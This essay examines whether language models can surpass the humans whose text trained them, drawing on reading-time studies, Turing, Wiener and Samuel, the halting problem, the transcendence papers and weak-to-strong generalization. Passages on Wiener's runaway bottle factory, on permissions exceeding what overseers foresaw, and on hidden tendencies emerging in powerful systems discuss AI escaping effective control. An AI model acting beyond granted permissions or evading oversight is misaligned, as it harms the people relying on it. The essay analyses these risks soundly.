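Researchers can directly compare how well people and models predict the next word. Oh and Linzen (2025) review the evidence in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* and conclude that current models do this much better than human readers.

They reached this question through research on reading. People read a word faster when they expect it, so psychologists measure reading times, by tracking the eyes or having readers press a key to reveal each word, and then check how well a model's probabilities match those times. In early studies, the models that predicted text best also matched human readers best. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found that further improvement in prediction made the match worse, because the models predicted words that still surprised people.

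Oh and Linzen attribute much of the difference to long-term memory. Many people who read "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" never learned that the next word is "Tupelo", or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as much. Models can also retain some passages after seeing them only a few times. In one analysis of reading times, proper names were among the words that models predicted much better than people did.

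The other cause they propose is short-term memory. A model can access every earlier word in a long text, and none of them fade. When a passage appears a second time, models give nearly every word in it a probability close to 1, while people remember it only roughly. Models also handle sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, better than people do. People often have to restart such sentences, perhaps because they can't keep both readings in mind.

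Some experiments with weakened models support this explanation. When researchers trained models on less text, or limited their access to earlier words, the models' predictions usually matched human reading better. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary. Most of the reading data come from ordinary texts such as newspaper articles, and the experiments that produced them did not vary what readers knew or could remember. Oh and Linzen propose experiments that would, for example, ask readers whether they already knew a fact and compare the reading times of those who did with those who didn't.

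These results show that training on human text keeps improving a model's predictions beyond the level of a human reader. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence. The author who wrote "Tupelo" knew where Elvis was born, and so would any reader who looked it up. Someone who believes that language models only store and retrieve what people wrote could accept all of these findings. Factoring an unfamiliar number or predicting the result of a new experiment would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because a model could not do either from memory alone.

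### What a demanding task leaves open

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky in the comments that prediction is not capped at human intelligence, but rejected part of his reasoning. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit answered that human brains also predict their input, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had helped to analyse the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required the friend's brain to model the combined results of a vast number of collisions. Kulveit argued that comparing the two tasks makes sense only if someone specifies how well each has to be done, since a person would predict web text worse than GPT-4 but can get through a human day, which GPT-4 could not.

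Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that human-level ability is not enough to do a GPT's task perfectly. Kulveit did not dispute that. His more important objection was that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a real model will learn, because a real model has a limited number of weights and does limited calculation for each token. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words and gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. Kulveit thought that a mind with limited resources would not waste them on this. He noted that people would also like to predict lottery numbers, and that this is no measure of how clever they are.

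Another commenter made the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. A program that chooses at random still wins a third of the time, so being trained on this very hard game doesn't make a program a code-breaker.

Factoring shows how training might fall short in practice. Suppose one token in a million in the training text is the first factor in a list like Yudkowsky's. A model that learns to factor saves 4.4 bits on each of those tokens, which lowers its average loss by 0.0000044 bits. If the model instead raises its probability for a common word from 0.50 to 0.51, and that word makes up one token in twenty, its average loss falls by about 0.0014 bits, more than 300 times as much. Gradient descent follows the slope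 of the average loss, so a rare skill has little influence on the weights.

A model can also achieve most of the reduction in loss without learning to factor. Since 79 × 97 is 7663, neither factor of 8051 can be smaller than 83. That leaves 83, 89 and 97, and guessing among three numbers gives a loss of 1.6 bits instead of 4.4. Or the model could memorise every product of two two-digit primes, since there are only 231. Low loss on such a list would therefore not prove that the model could factor. A tester would have to use larger numbers that did not appear in the model's training text.

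The objection that models won't learn rarely needed skills is weaker for skills that help with many kinds of text. Arithmetic appears in recipes, accounts and physics papers, and a model of how infections spread would help predict news stories as well as medical records. Developers can also change how often a skill comes up, as the K2 Team did by training on millions of program-generated mathematics problems. The difficulty of predicting text determines only whether a model can still improve, while the skills it learns depend on its size, the mixture of text and the training method.

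It is also possible that models get their most useful abilities by copying how people think. The commenter who proposed the encrypted game suggested testing this by having a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, then having it predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model also picks up knowledge about news stories that no person has put into words. A model that relied mostly on copied reasoning could still outperform the people who wrote its training text by combining more facts or working faster, but it would be closer to an imitator than Yudkowsky's title suggests.

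### Predicting mistakes

Human text is full of errors, and a model lowers its loss by predicting them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays the part, but she isn't as prone to error as the person she is playing.

Even a model that can multiply well will reproduce people's mistakes if it predicts their writing accurately. Suppose a third of seven-year-olds who attempt 7 × 8 write 54, and a base model has to continue a page from a seven-year-old's exercise book. The model minimizes its loss by giving 54 a probability of one third, so at a sampling temperature of 1 it will write 54 a third of the time. Better training on similar pages would only make its error rate match the children's more closely.

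Kulveit doubts that a model predicting a person's mistakes always knows better than that person. Some mistakes are systematic, and the simplest way to predict them may be to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind them. Others are random, and predicting each one would take more information than any model has. Correctly predicting either kind of mistake doesn't require the model to know the right answer.

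A model can therefore predict text well and still give poor answers. Users may get better answers by giving it text that an expert would plausibly continue, and developers use post-training to make good answers the norm. Whether a model could outscore all its sources without such help is a separate, mathematical question.

Another objection, which one commenter attributes to LeCun, is that small errors build up. A model learns to continue text written by people, but when it writes at length it has to continue its own. If it writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it will treat the mistake as a fact, and the rest of the game may turn into nonsense. The commenter had seen ChatGPT do this in 2023. But people also make mistakes and correct them later in the same text, so a model can learn to correct mistakes from text as well.

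More recently, the AGI Friday post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors* estimated that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would achieve more than a week with a full-time junior programmer. If that is even roughly right, errors do not inevitably ruin long pieces of work. However, this is one user's opinion, and Claude is not a pure predictor of human text. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had already said that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained only to predict people were of only academic interest, because developers were adding synthetic data and human feedback.

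## Whether a program can exceed what its programmers put into it

The belief that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it is much older than language models. People usually trace it to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine in Note G, the last of seven notes she added to the article, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

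People who repeat Lovelace's second sentence often add the word "only". The mathematician Alan Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Lovelace did not write that word. She did set a limit in the next few lines, where she denied that the engine could anticipate any mathematical truth and said its job was to help people use what they already knew.

This limit concerns methods more than results. In Note F, Lovelace explained that the engine could work out a formula that nobody had ever worked out, if someone knew the steps. Her example was the Moon's orbit. Three astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe its irregularities. They disagreed on the sign of 14, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. Lovelace expected the engine to remove such errors and so give its programmers correct answers that they did not have. She thought it might also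 reach results that people never could in practice.

### Turing's replies

Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could learn. But Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could have learned too.

Turing then considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly or had wrongly assumed that two voltages were equal. He also thought that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. People don't, so a machine that only works out the consequences of its rules can still produce results that are new to its programmer.

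Surprise is weak evidence of a program's ability, because errors can also surprise people. Turing's examples of machines surprising him were partly about his own mistakes.

Turing's argument about learning is stronger. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with reward signals that make the preceding behaviour more likely. He had tried this and taught a machine "a few things". Turing accepted that a machine's basic rules stay fixed, since they already describe how it will react to anything that happens to it. Learning changes other, less fundamental rules that hold only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the training code corresponds to the fixed rules and the weights to the rules that change.

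Turing concluded that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to picture every step clearly. Turing thought the difficulty of doing this already made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

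### Wiener, Samuel and a game of checkers

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how such programs work. The program scores each possible move on features such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and plays the move with the highest total. It periodically examines the record of past games, works out which weights best fit the games that were won, and continues playing with those weights.

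Suppose a move wins one piece but leaves the player with three fewer moves to choose from. With a weight of 1 for a piece and 0.2 for each available move, the move scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the program chooses it over a quiet move that scores 0. If the program then raises the second weight to 0.5 based on its past games, the same move scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the program chooses the quiet move instead, although no one has changed its code.

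Samuel reported in 1959 that his program became a better player than he was after 8 to 10 hours of play. Wiener, who credited IBM without naming Samuel, put the time at 10 to 20 hours. He used the case to dispute the common opinion that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener acknowledged that the programmer had fixed the list of features. He also noticed that even a program that could beat its author played clumsily at the end of a game. Its design made it use the same strategy throughout, and a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

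Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximizes production. The owner could be bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also quotes him as writing, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

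Samuel was denying that his program had aims of its own. He had chosen the goal of winning and written the rule for adjusting the weights. He can't have meant that a machine never plays better than its programmer, because he knew that his program could beat him. Wiener claimed that a machine can outdo its makers and escape their effective control, which it could do without any will, as when the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked.

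Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and objected to people who attack the computer "for man's failings". But he also expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond them.

### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). To pass, a machine must produce something by a process it can repeat, which rules out a hardware fluke. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the machine produced it. Turing's misjudged voltages would not count, because he could have explained them afterwards. Samuel's program would also fail, because Samuel could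 print the weights and show how they led to each move.

Whether a language model passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. Developers can in principle record every multiplication that leads to a sentence. If that record counts as an explanation, no program running normally on an ordinary computer can pass, however capable. If an explanation must also make clear what the numbers represent, current models pass easily, even with dull output. When Claude first learned where to break a line of text, nobody could explain how it did so. Anthropic's researchers later found part of the mechanism, which brought Claude closer to failing the test even though the model had not changed. The test therefore measures how well people understand a machine rather than how original it is.

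### Four meanings of "bounded by its code"

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) recalled a saying that was common at early computing conferences, that computers never go beyond their programs unless they break down. He thought it had begun to wear thin now that programs could play draughts and prove simple theorems. Two years later Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. Burck was right about where the conclusions come from, but this doesn't answer Good's doubt, because people who say that code limits a program may mean any of four things:

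- The code determines every step that the program takes.
- The author of the code intended the result.
- The author could have foreseen the result.
- The code caps how difficult a task the program can do.

Roughly speaking, code determines every step of an ordinary program. For a language model, the "code" would have to include the weights, the user's input and the random numbers that pick one token from several likely ones. Even if all of these are fixed, so that the output is always the same, none of the other three claims follows.

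Every software bug shows that a program can follow its code exactly and produce something its author did not intend. In an early example from Lovelace's notes, her table of instructions for calculating the Bernoulli numbers has one division the wrong way round. An engine that followed the table would have given an answer that neither she nor Babbage intended.

Programmers also can't always foresee what their code will do, even when it is short and has no bugs. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A student could write a ten-line program that tests these numbers in order and stops at the first counterexample. The student could explain every line, but to foresee whether the program will ever stop, they would have to settle a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for more than 250 years.

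Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can make such predictions, a result now known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If someone wrote a checker that could always tell whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, someone else could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read the text of any program and run the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. It would then run forever if the checker's result was "stops", and stop if the result was "runs forever". When given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted, so no checker can always be right.

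Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem shows that if a question about what programs compute, such as whether a program would ever print a certain word, has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, then no method answers it correctly for every program.

These theorems concern all possible programs at once, and they don't imply that any particular AI system is unpredictable. Engineers prove useful facts about individual programs, especially programs they have written with such proofs in mind. A language model always finishes calculating its next token after a fixed amount of work, so anyone with the weights can find out what it does with a given input by running it. But this doesn't predict the output before the model runs, and nobody can run every input. A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, like that of the larger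 K2-Horizon models, allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token inputs.

Testing a program on some inputs may not reveal how it will respond to others. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried.

The remaining claim is that a program's code limits how difficult a task it can do. This claim matters most to people who doubt how far AI can go. Samuel's checkers program is a counterexample if the limit is supposed to be the programmer's own ability. A more extreme example comes from mathematics. A short program can go through every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one is a valid proof from a given set of axioms. With unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that follows from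 them, including theorems far beyond its author. In practice it would achieve almost nothing, because with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. The program is limited by computing time and a poor search method. A better method would help, even if the person who wrote it could not prove the theorems.

Code imposes some limits. A program without a network connection can't look up today's news, and no program can solve the halting problem. But these limits don't prevent a program from being cleverer than its programmer. A 1977 article in Creative Computing described two conclusions that people wrongly draw from the fact that programs follow instructions: that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, and that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

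Samuel's statement that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in is true of any program without outside input, if "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions. A few lines of code can print the digits of π for as long as the computer runs, and every digit follows from those lines. But nobody knew the trillionth digit until a computer had calculated it, so in this sense the statement sets no useful limit on what we can learn from such a program.

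A learning program's code doesn't determine what it will do on its own, because the program also learns from data. Karpathy's microgpt, which is 200 lines of code, learned to make up first names from a file of real ones. If the same code were trained on a file of town names, it would make up town names. People therefore put both code and data into a learning system, but large developers train on far more text than anyone could read, so they can choose a collection without knowing most of what is in it.

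### Grown more than built

Some developers of large language models say "programming" is the wrong word for what they do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "generative AI systems are grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compares training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. People set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results, and they find it hard to explain.

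Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue, in the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that engineers understand the process that produces an AI system but not what goes on inside it. Amodei concludes that researchers urgently need to learn to read models' inner workings, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world should stop trying to build superhuman AI.

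The comparison with growing gives good reason to doubt that designers intended or could have foreseen everything a model does. It gives much less reason to think that the model is capable. Training found the weights of microgpt and Kimi K3 in the same way, but microgpt can only invent names. People can also control what they grow without fully understanding it. Farmers controlled their crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and the K2 Team could similarly train away its model's /workspace habit without finding the weights responsible.

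However, a farmer can see what a plant is like before deciding whether to sow its seeds again, while developers can respond to a habit only if they notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about tendencies that would not show up until a system was powerful enough to act on them, but the fact that models are grown doesn't by itself establish that they have such tendencies.

### Control without foresight

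Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, so their argument doesn't depend on code limiting what a system can do. People still choose a system's data, objectives and permissions, and decide where to deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers and users to rely on methods from other fields of engineering, such as monitoring, audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Banks similarly require a second signature on large payments, a safeguard that works without knowing what the clerks are thinking.

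Samuel argued that control comes from the programmer's instructions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it comes mainly from the organizations that use the system. Their position is much harder to refute with examples of programs that outdo or surprise their programmers, because a model could prove theorems that its designers can't follow and still have no access to anyone's bank account.

Their position is weaker on permissions, because people who grant one have to guess what the system could do with it. Someone who lets a coding assistant run programs to test its work has also allowed it to do anything else those programs can do on that computer. If the assistant is more capable than anyone foresaw, the permission covers more than the person realised. Useful systems also tend to need more freedom. Wiener saw this as a contradiction in the wish for an intelligent slave: "Complete subservience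 and complete intelligence do not go together."

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to have time to correct such guesses. They think AI will spread slowly through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will extend a system's permissions as they gain experience with it. The bottle factory is a hard case for this answer because its owner always had the authority to stop production but found out too late that he needed to.

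## Whether a perfect imitator can outperform the people it imitates

Samuel's checkers program could learn from which games ended in a win. A model that only imitates gets no such feedback, so even perfect training might seem to make it only as good as the people it copies.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put this in a form that mathematics can settle. They imagine k people, all called experts however weak they are, who answer the same kind of question. A reward r(x, y) measures how good answer y is to question x, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward on a test for someone whose answers follow the probabilities f. A model f̂ that has learned from experts f₁ to fₖ achieves transcendence if

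R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The model therefore has to beat the best of its sources, as the score of 90 did in the earlier exam example.

### Why exact copying gives an average result

Zhang and colleagues first prove that a perfect imitator cannot achieve transcendence if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. They assume unlimited training data and a model that can represent any pattern in it. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model gives each answer exactly the probability with which it occurs in the data. This is the average of the experts' own probabilities:

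f̂(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

If the software samples answers at these probabilities, the model's expected reward is also the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

Three experts who would score 50, 60 and 85 therefore produce a model that scores 65, their average. More text or computing power would not lift it above the best expert, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

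This is the best argument that imitation sets a ceiling. Its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but two of them often fail in practice. Software can alter the model's probabilities before sampling, and people write more often about some subjects than others.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose in a chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator gives the moves the same probabilities. If the software samples from these probabilities unaltered, the model finds the best move 40% of the time. But if the temperature is set near zero, the software always picks the most likely move, so the model finds the best move every time.

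Now suppose that players still find the best move 40% of the time, but half of all their choices fall on one tempting mistake and the remaining 10% on another. The likeliest move is now the tempting mistake, so at a temperature near zero the model is always wrong. The table shows how often the model finds the best move in each case:

| Temperature | Errors scattered over six moves | Half of all choices on one error |
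|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A temperature of T in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each of the six 0.1s becomes 0.01. After rescaling, the best move's probability is 0.16 out of 0.22, or 73%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature far enough produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best expert. A single expert is enough if that person's mistakes are random. With several experts, it can work even if each keeps making the same mistake, as long as their mistakes differ. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise always pushes a pawn, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise always retreats a knight. In the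 average of the two, the best move has a probability of 40% and each bad move only 30%, so the most likely move is the best one.

In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same research, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a beginner playing chess in an auditorium full of weak players who shout suggestions. If the beginner always plays the loudest suggestion, most blunders disappear, because the weak players overlook different dangers.

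### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million weights each on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The full collection contained about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and another from players up to 1500, roughly the rating of an average player. The models, called ChessFormers, received each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and they got no reward for winning. They also had no post-training, so the experiment directly tests what imitation can do.

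Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, although the paper later gives about 1450 for the model with the cap of 1000. That model was rated at least 450 points higher than anyone it had learned from. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with the cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

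The researchers then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. In most positions the gain was small, but in a few it was more than five points. This fits the idea that low temperature helps mainly by preventing occasional blunders.

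Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because stronger players make less varied mistakes. They measured how widely players' moves were spread in common positions and found a narrower spread in the data sets with higher caps, as they had predicted. They could measure this only in openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur just once. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, could not get much past 1500 whatever it learned from, which would also explain why all three models ended up near that rating. Training larger models on the same games would help to show which explanation is right.

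The result for weak players does not depend on this one design. An earlier chess model, Maia 1, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently played at about 1500. Zhang and Malach say that Maia 1 gave them the idea for the research.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. They did not compare the models' performance with that of the people who wrote the training text, so this result does not show that the models achieved transcendence.

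### Whether this is only crowd averaging

Critics object that "transcendence" is a grand name for an effect statisticians have known for more than a century. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. The median of nearly 800 guesses was within 1% of the right answer, but people don't generally take this as evidence that the crowd had gone beyond human ability.

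Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They describe the effect as the wisdom of the crowd and write that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. The effect also helps least on hard problems, where people most want to know whether AI can surpass them. If nearly all experts make the same mistake about such a problem, a model that chooses the likeliest answer will repeat the mistake more reliably than any one of them.

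Even if averaging explains ChessFormer's success, the model is still a counterexample to the claim that an imitator cannot beat the people it imitates. That claim is about results, however they are achieved. ChessFormer's task also differed from Galton's. Everyone in his crowd guessed the weight of the same ox, so he only had to collect the guesses. In chess, most positions after about the 15th move are new, so the training data contain no moves to average for them. The model had to estimate what many weak players would have done in positions that none of them had faced.

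### Knowing whom to imitate

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes their scattered errors. In skill selection, it follows whichever people know the subject. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

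For the experiments, the researchers built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They copied its structure from a real database and had a language model invent the names, so that no model could have already read the facts. Each simulated expert had a partly wrong version of the world and wrote short paragraphs based on it. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and then had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

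In the denoising test, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave a variety of wrong answers, so the truth was usually the most common answer. When the software always chose the most likely answer, the model was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

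Real people often share their misconceptions, and then choosing the commonest answer does not help. Selection still can. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each would score 60% on a test divided equally between the two fields. Suppose also that each has written 90% of the text about their own field. On a legal question, a perfect imitator answers as the lawyer would with probability 0.9 and as the chemist would with probability 0.1. Its chance of being right is

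0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The same is true of chemistry questions, so the imitator scores 84% on the whole test at a temperature of 1. It beats each source by 24 points without any voting. This is consistent with the averaging proof, which assumed that both people were equally likely to have answered each question.

The gain depends on who writes about what. If the lawyer and the chemist have each written a share s of the text about their own field, the imitator scores 0.3 + 0.6s. With equal shares, it scores 60%, the same as each of them. If they wrote mostly about the field they did not understand, so that s was 0.1, the imitator would score 36%, less than either of them.

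Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, a and b. Let rₐ and r_b be their expected rewards on a question, and gₐ and g_b the probabilities that each of them was the one who wrote about it. At a temperature of 1, transcendence requires that

average of (rₐ − r_b) · (gₐ − g_b) > 0

The person who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in both fields. Meeting the condition does not guarantee transcendence, because one expert may be so much better overall that mixing in any of the other's answers makes the result worse.

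In their test of selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model was right almost every time, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. The software appears to have chosen the most likely answer in this test too, so voting probably contributed to the scores. It is also uncertain how closely real writers keep to subjects they know. Chemists probably write most of the text about chemical synthesis, but many people without medical training write about diets and vaccines.

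Selection also gives a model breadth rather than depth. The imitator in the example gets 84% of legal questions right, while the lawyer gets 90%. It outscores the lawyer overall only because the test includes chemistry. Much of what seems superhuman about a chatbot could be breadth, since no person can discuss law, chemistry and Dostoevsky equally well.

### Combining what different people know

For skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues used questions that no single expert could answer. For instance, one expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer received, but neither alone could say which award the film's writer received.

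The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on the single facts. They also gave it 80,000 examples that linked two facts known to the same expert, such as who wrote a film and which award that writer won. They then tested it on links between facts known to different experts. It answered 34% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. Simple guessing, such as always naming the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in several ways during training raised the score to 37%. When the model could write the name of the connecting person or thing before its answer, the score rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing the name turns the task into selection, because the model then only needs to recall two facts in turn, each of which some expert knew.

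A model could memorize the 80,000 linked examples one by one, or it could memorize the 54,500 single facts and learn a general rule for linking them. The second option takes less memory unless the rule is very complicated, which may explain why a model would learn to combine facts at all. A learner that always preferred the simplest solution would therefore learn the rule and could apply it to any two facts. The model knew nearly all the single facts but got only 34% of the new links right, which suggests that actual training favours the simplest solution only weakly.

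Even so, the model gave correct answers that none of its sources knew, so it exceeded its data in the strongest of the three senses. But each answer followed from facts in the training text. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which presumably means gaining an ability that the sources lacked even in part. Training on rewards, which is not imitation, might produce such abilities.

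### Stronger students of weak teachers

A model may also outperform a teacher because it learned something useful beforehand. In late 2023 OpenAI released a study of whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems were available for the experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much stronger base model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success was

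share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a term to the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when they were only slightly stronger than their supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This is discouraging for preference training, which relies on such predictions.

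The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, although larger students copied less than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues cite this research as further evidence that models can improve on the experts who generate their data. It supports a narrower conclusion than ChessFormer does, because GPT-4 had not outperformed all its sources. Before it saw the weak labels, it had learned from text by many people who could do the tasks well. The labels may mainly have shown it which of its existing abilities to use. To address this problem, Burns and colleagues also tested image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. These models had never seen a correct label, but they still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap when an older, weaker image classifier supplied the labels. So a model that has already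 learned enough from other data can outperform the mediocre examples it is later trained on.

OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company.

### Errors that none of the sources made

An imitator can also do worse than everyone it learned from. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a model may have to produce false statements even if its training text contains only true ones.

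Their result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability occur, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it learned from. Training a model to predict text well pushes it towards calibration.

The result also applies only to what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose half of the posts about lunch in the training text describe a lunch that appears there only once. A method that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 then estimates that about half of the lunches in further posts will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of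 its probability to lunches absent from its training text. Nothing in that text distinguishes the new lunches that took place from the far more numerous imaginary ones, so nearly all the new lunches the model describes will be false.

In general, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms

One of the small terms depends on the ratio of true statements to false ones and is usually tiny. The other is 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, it is 0.7 percentage points.

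This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues proved about perfect imitators, because they assumed unlimited data. With unlimited data from truthful sources, a model would write only truths. With limited data, a model can learn how often people report new lunches but not which lunches they will report. It can therefore match the overall pattern of its sources and still make errors that none of them made.

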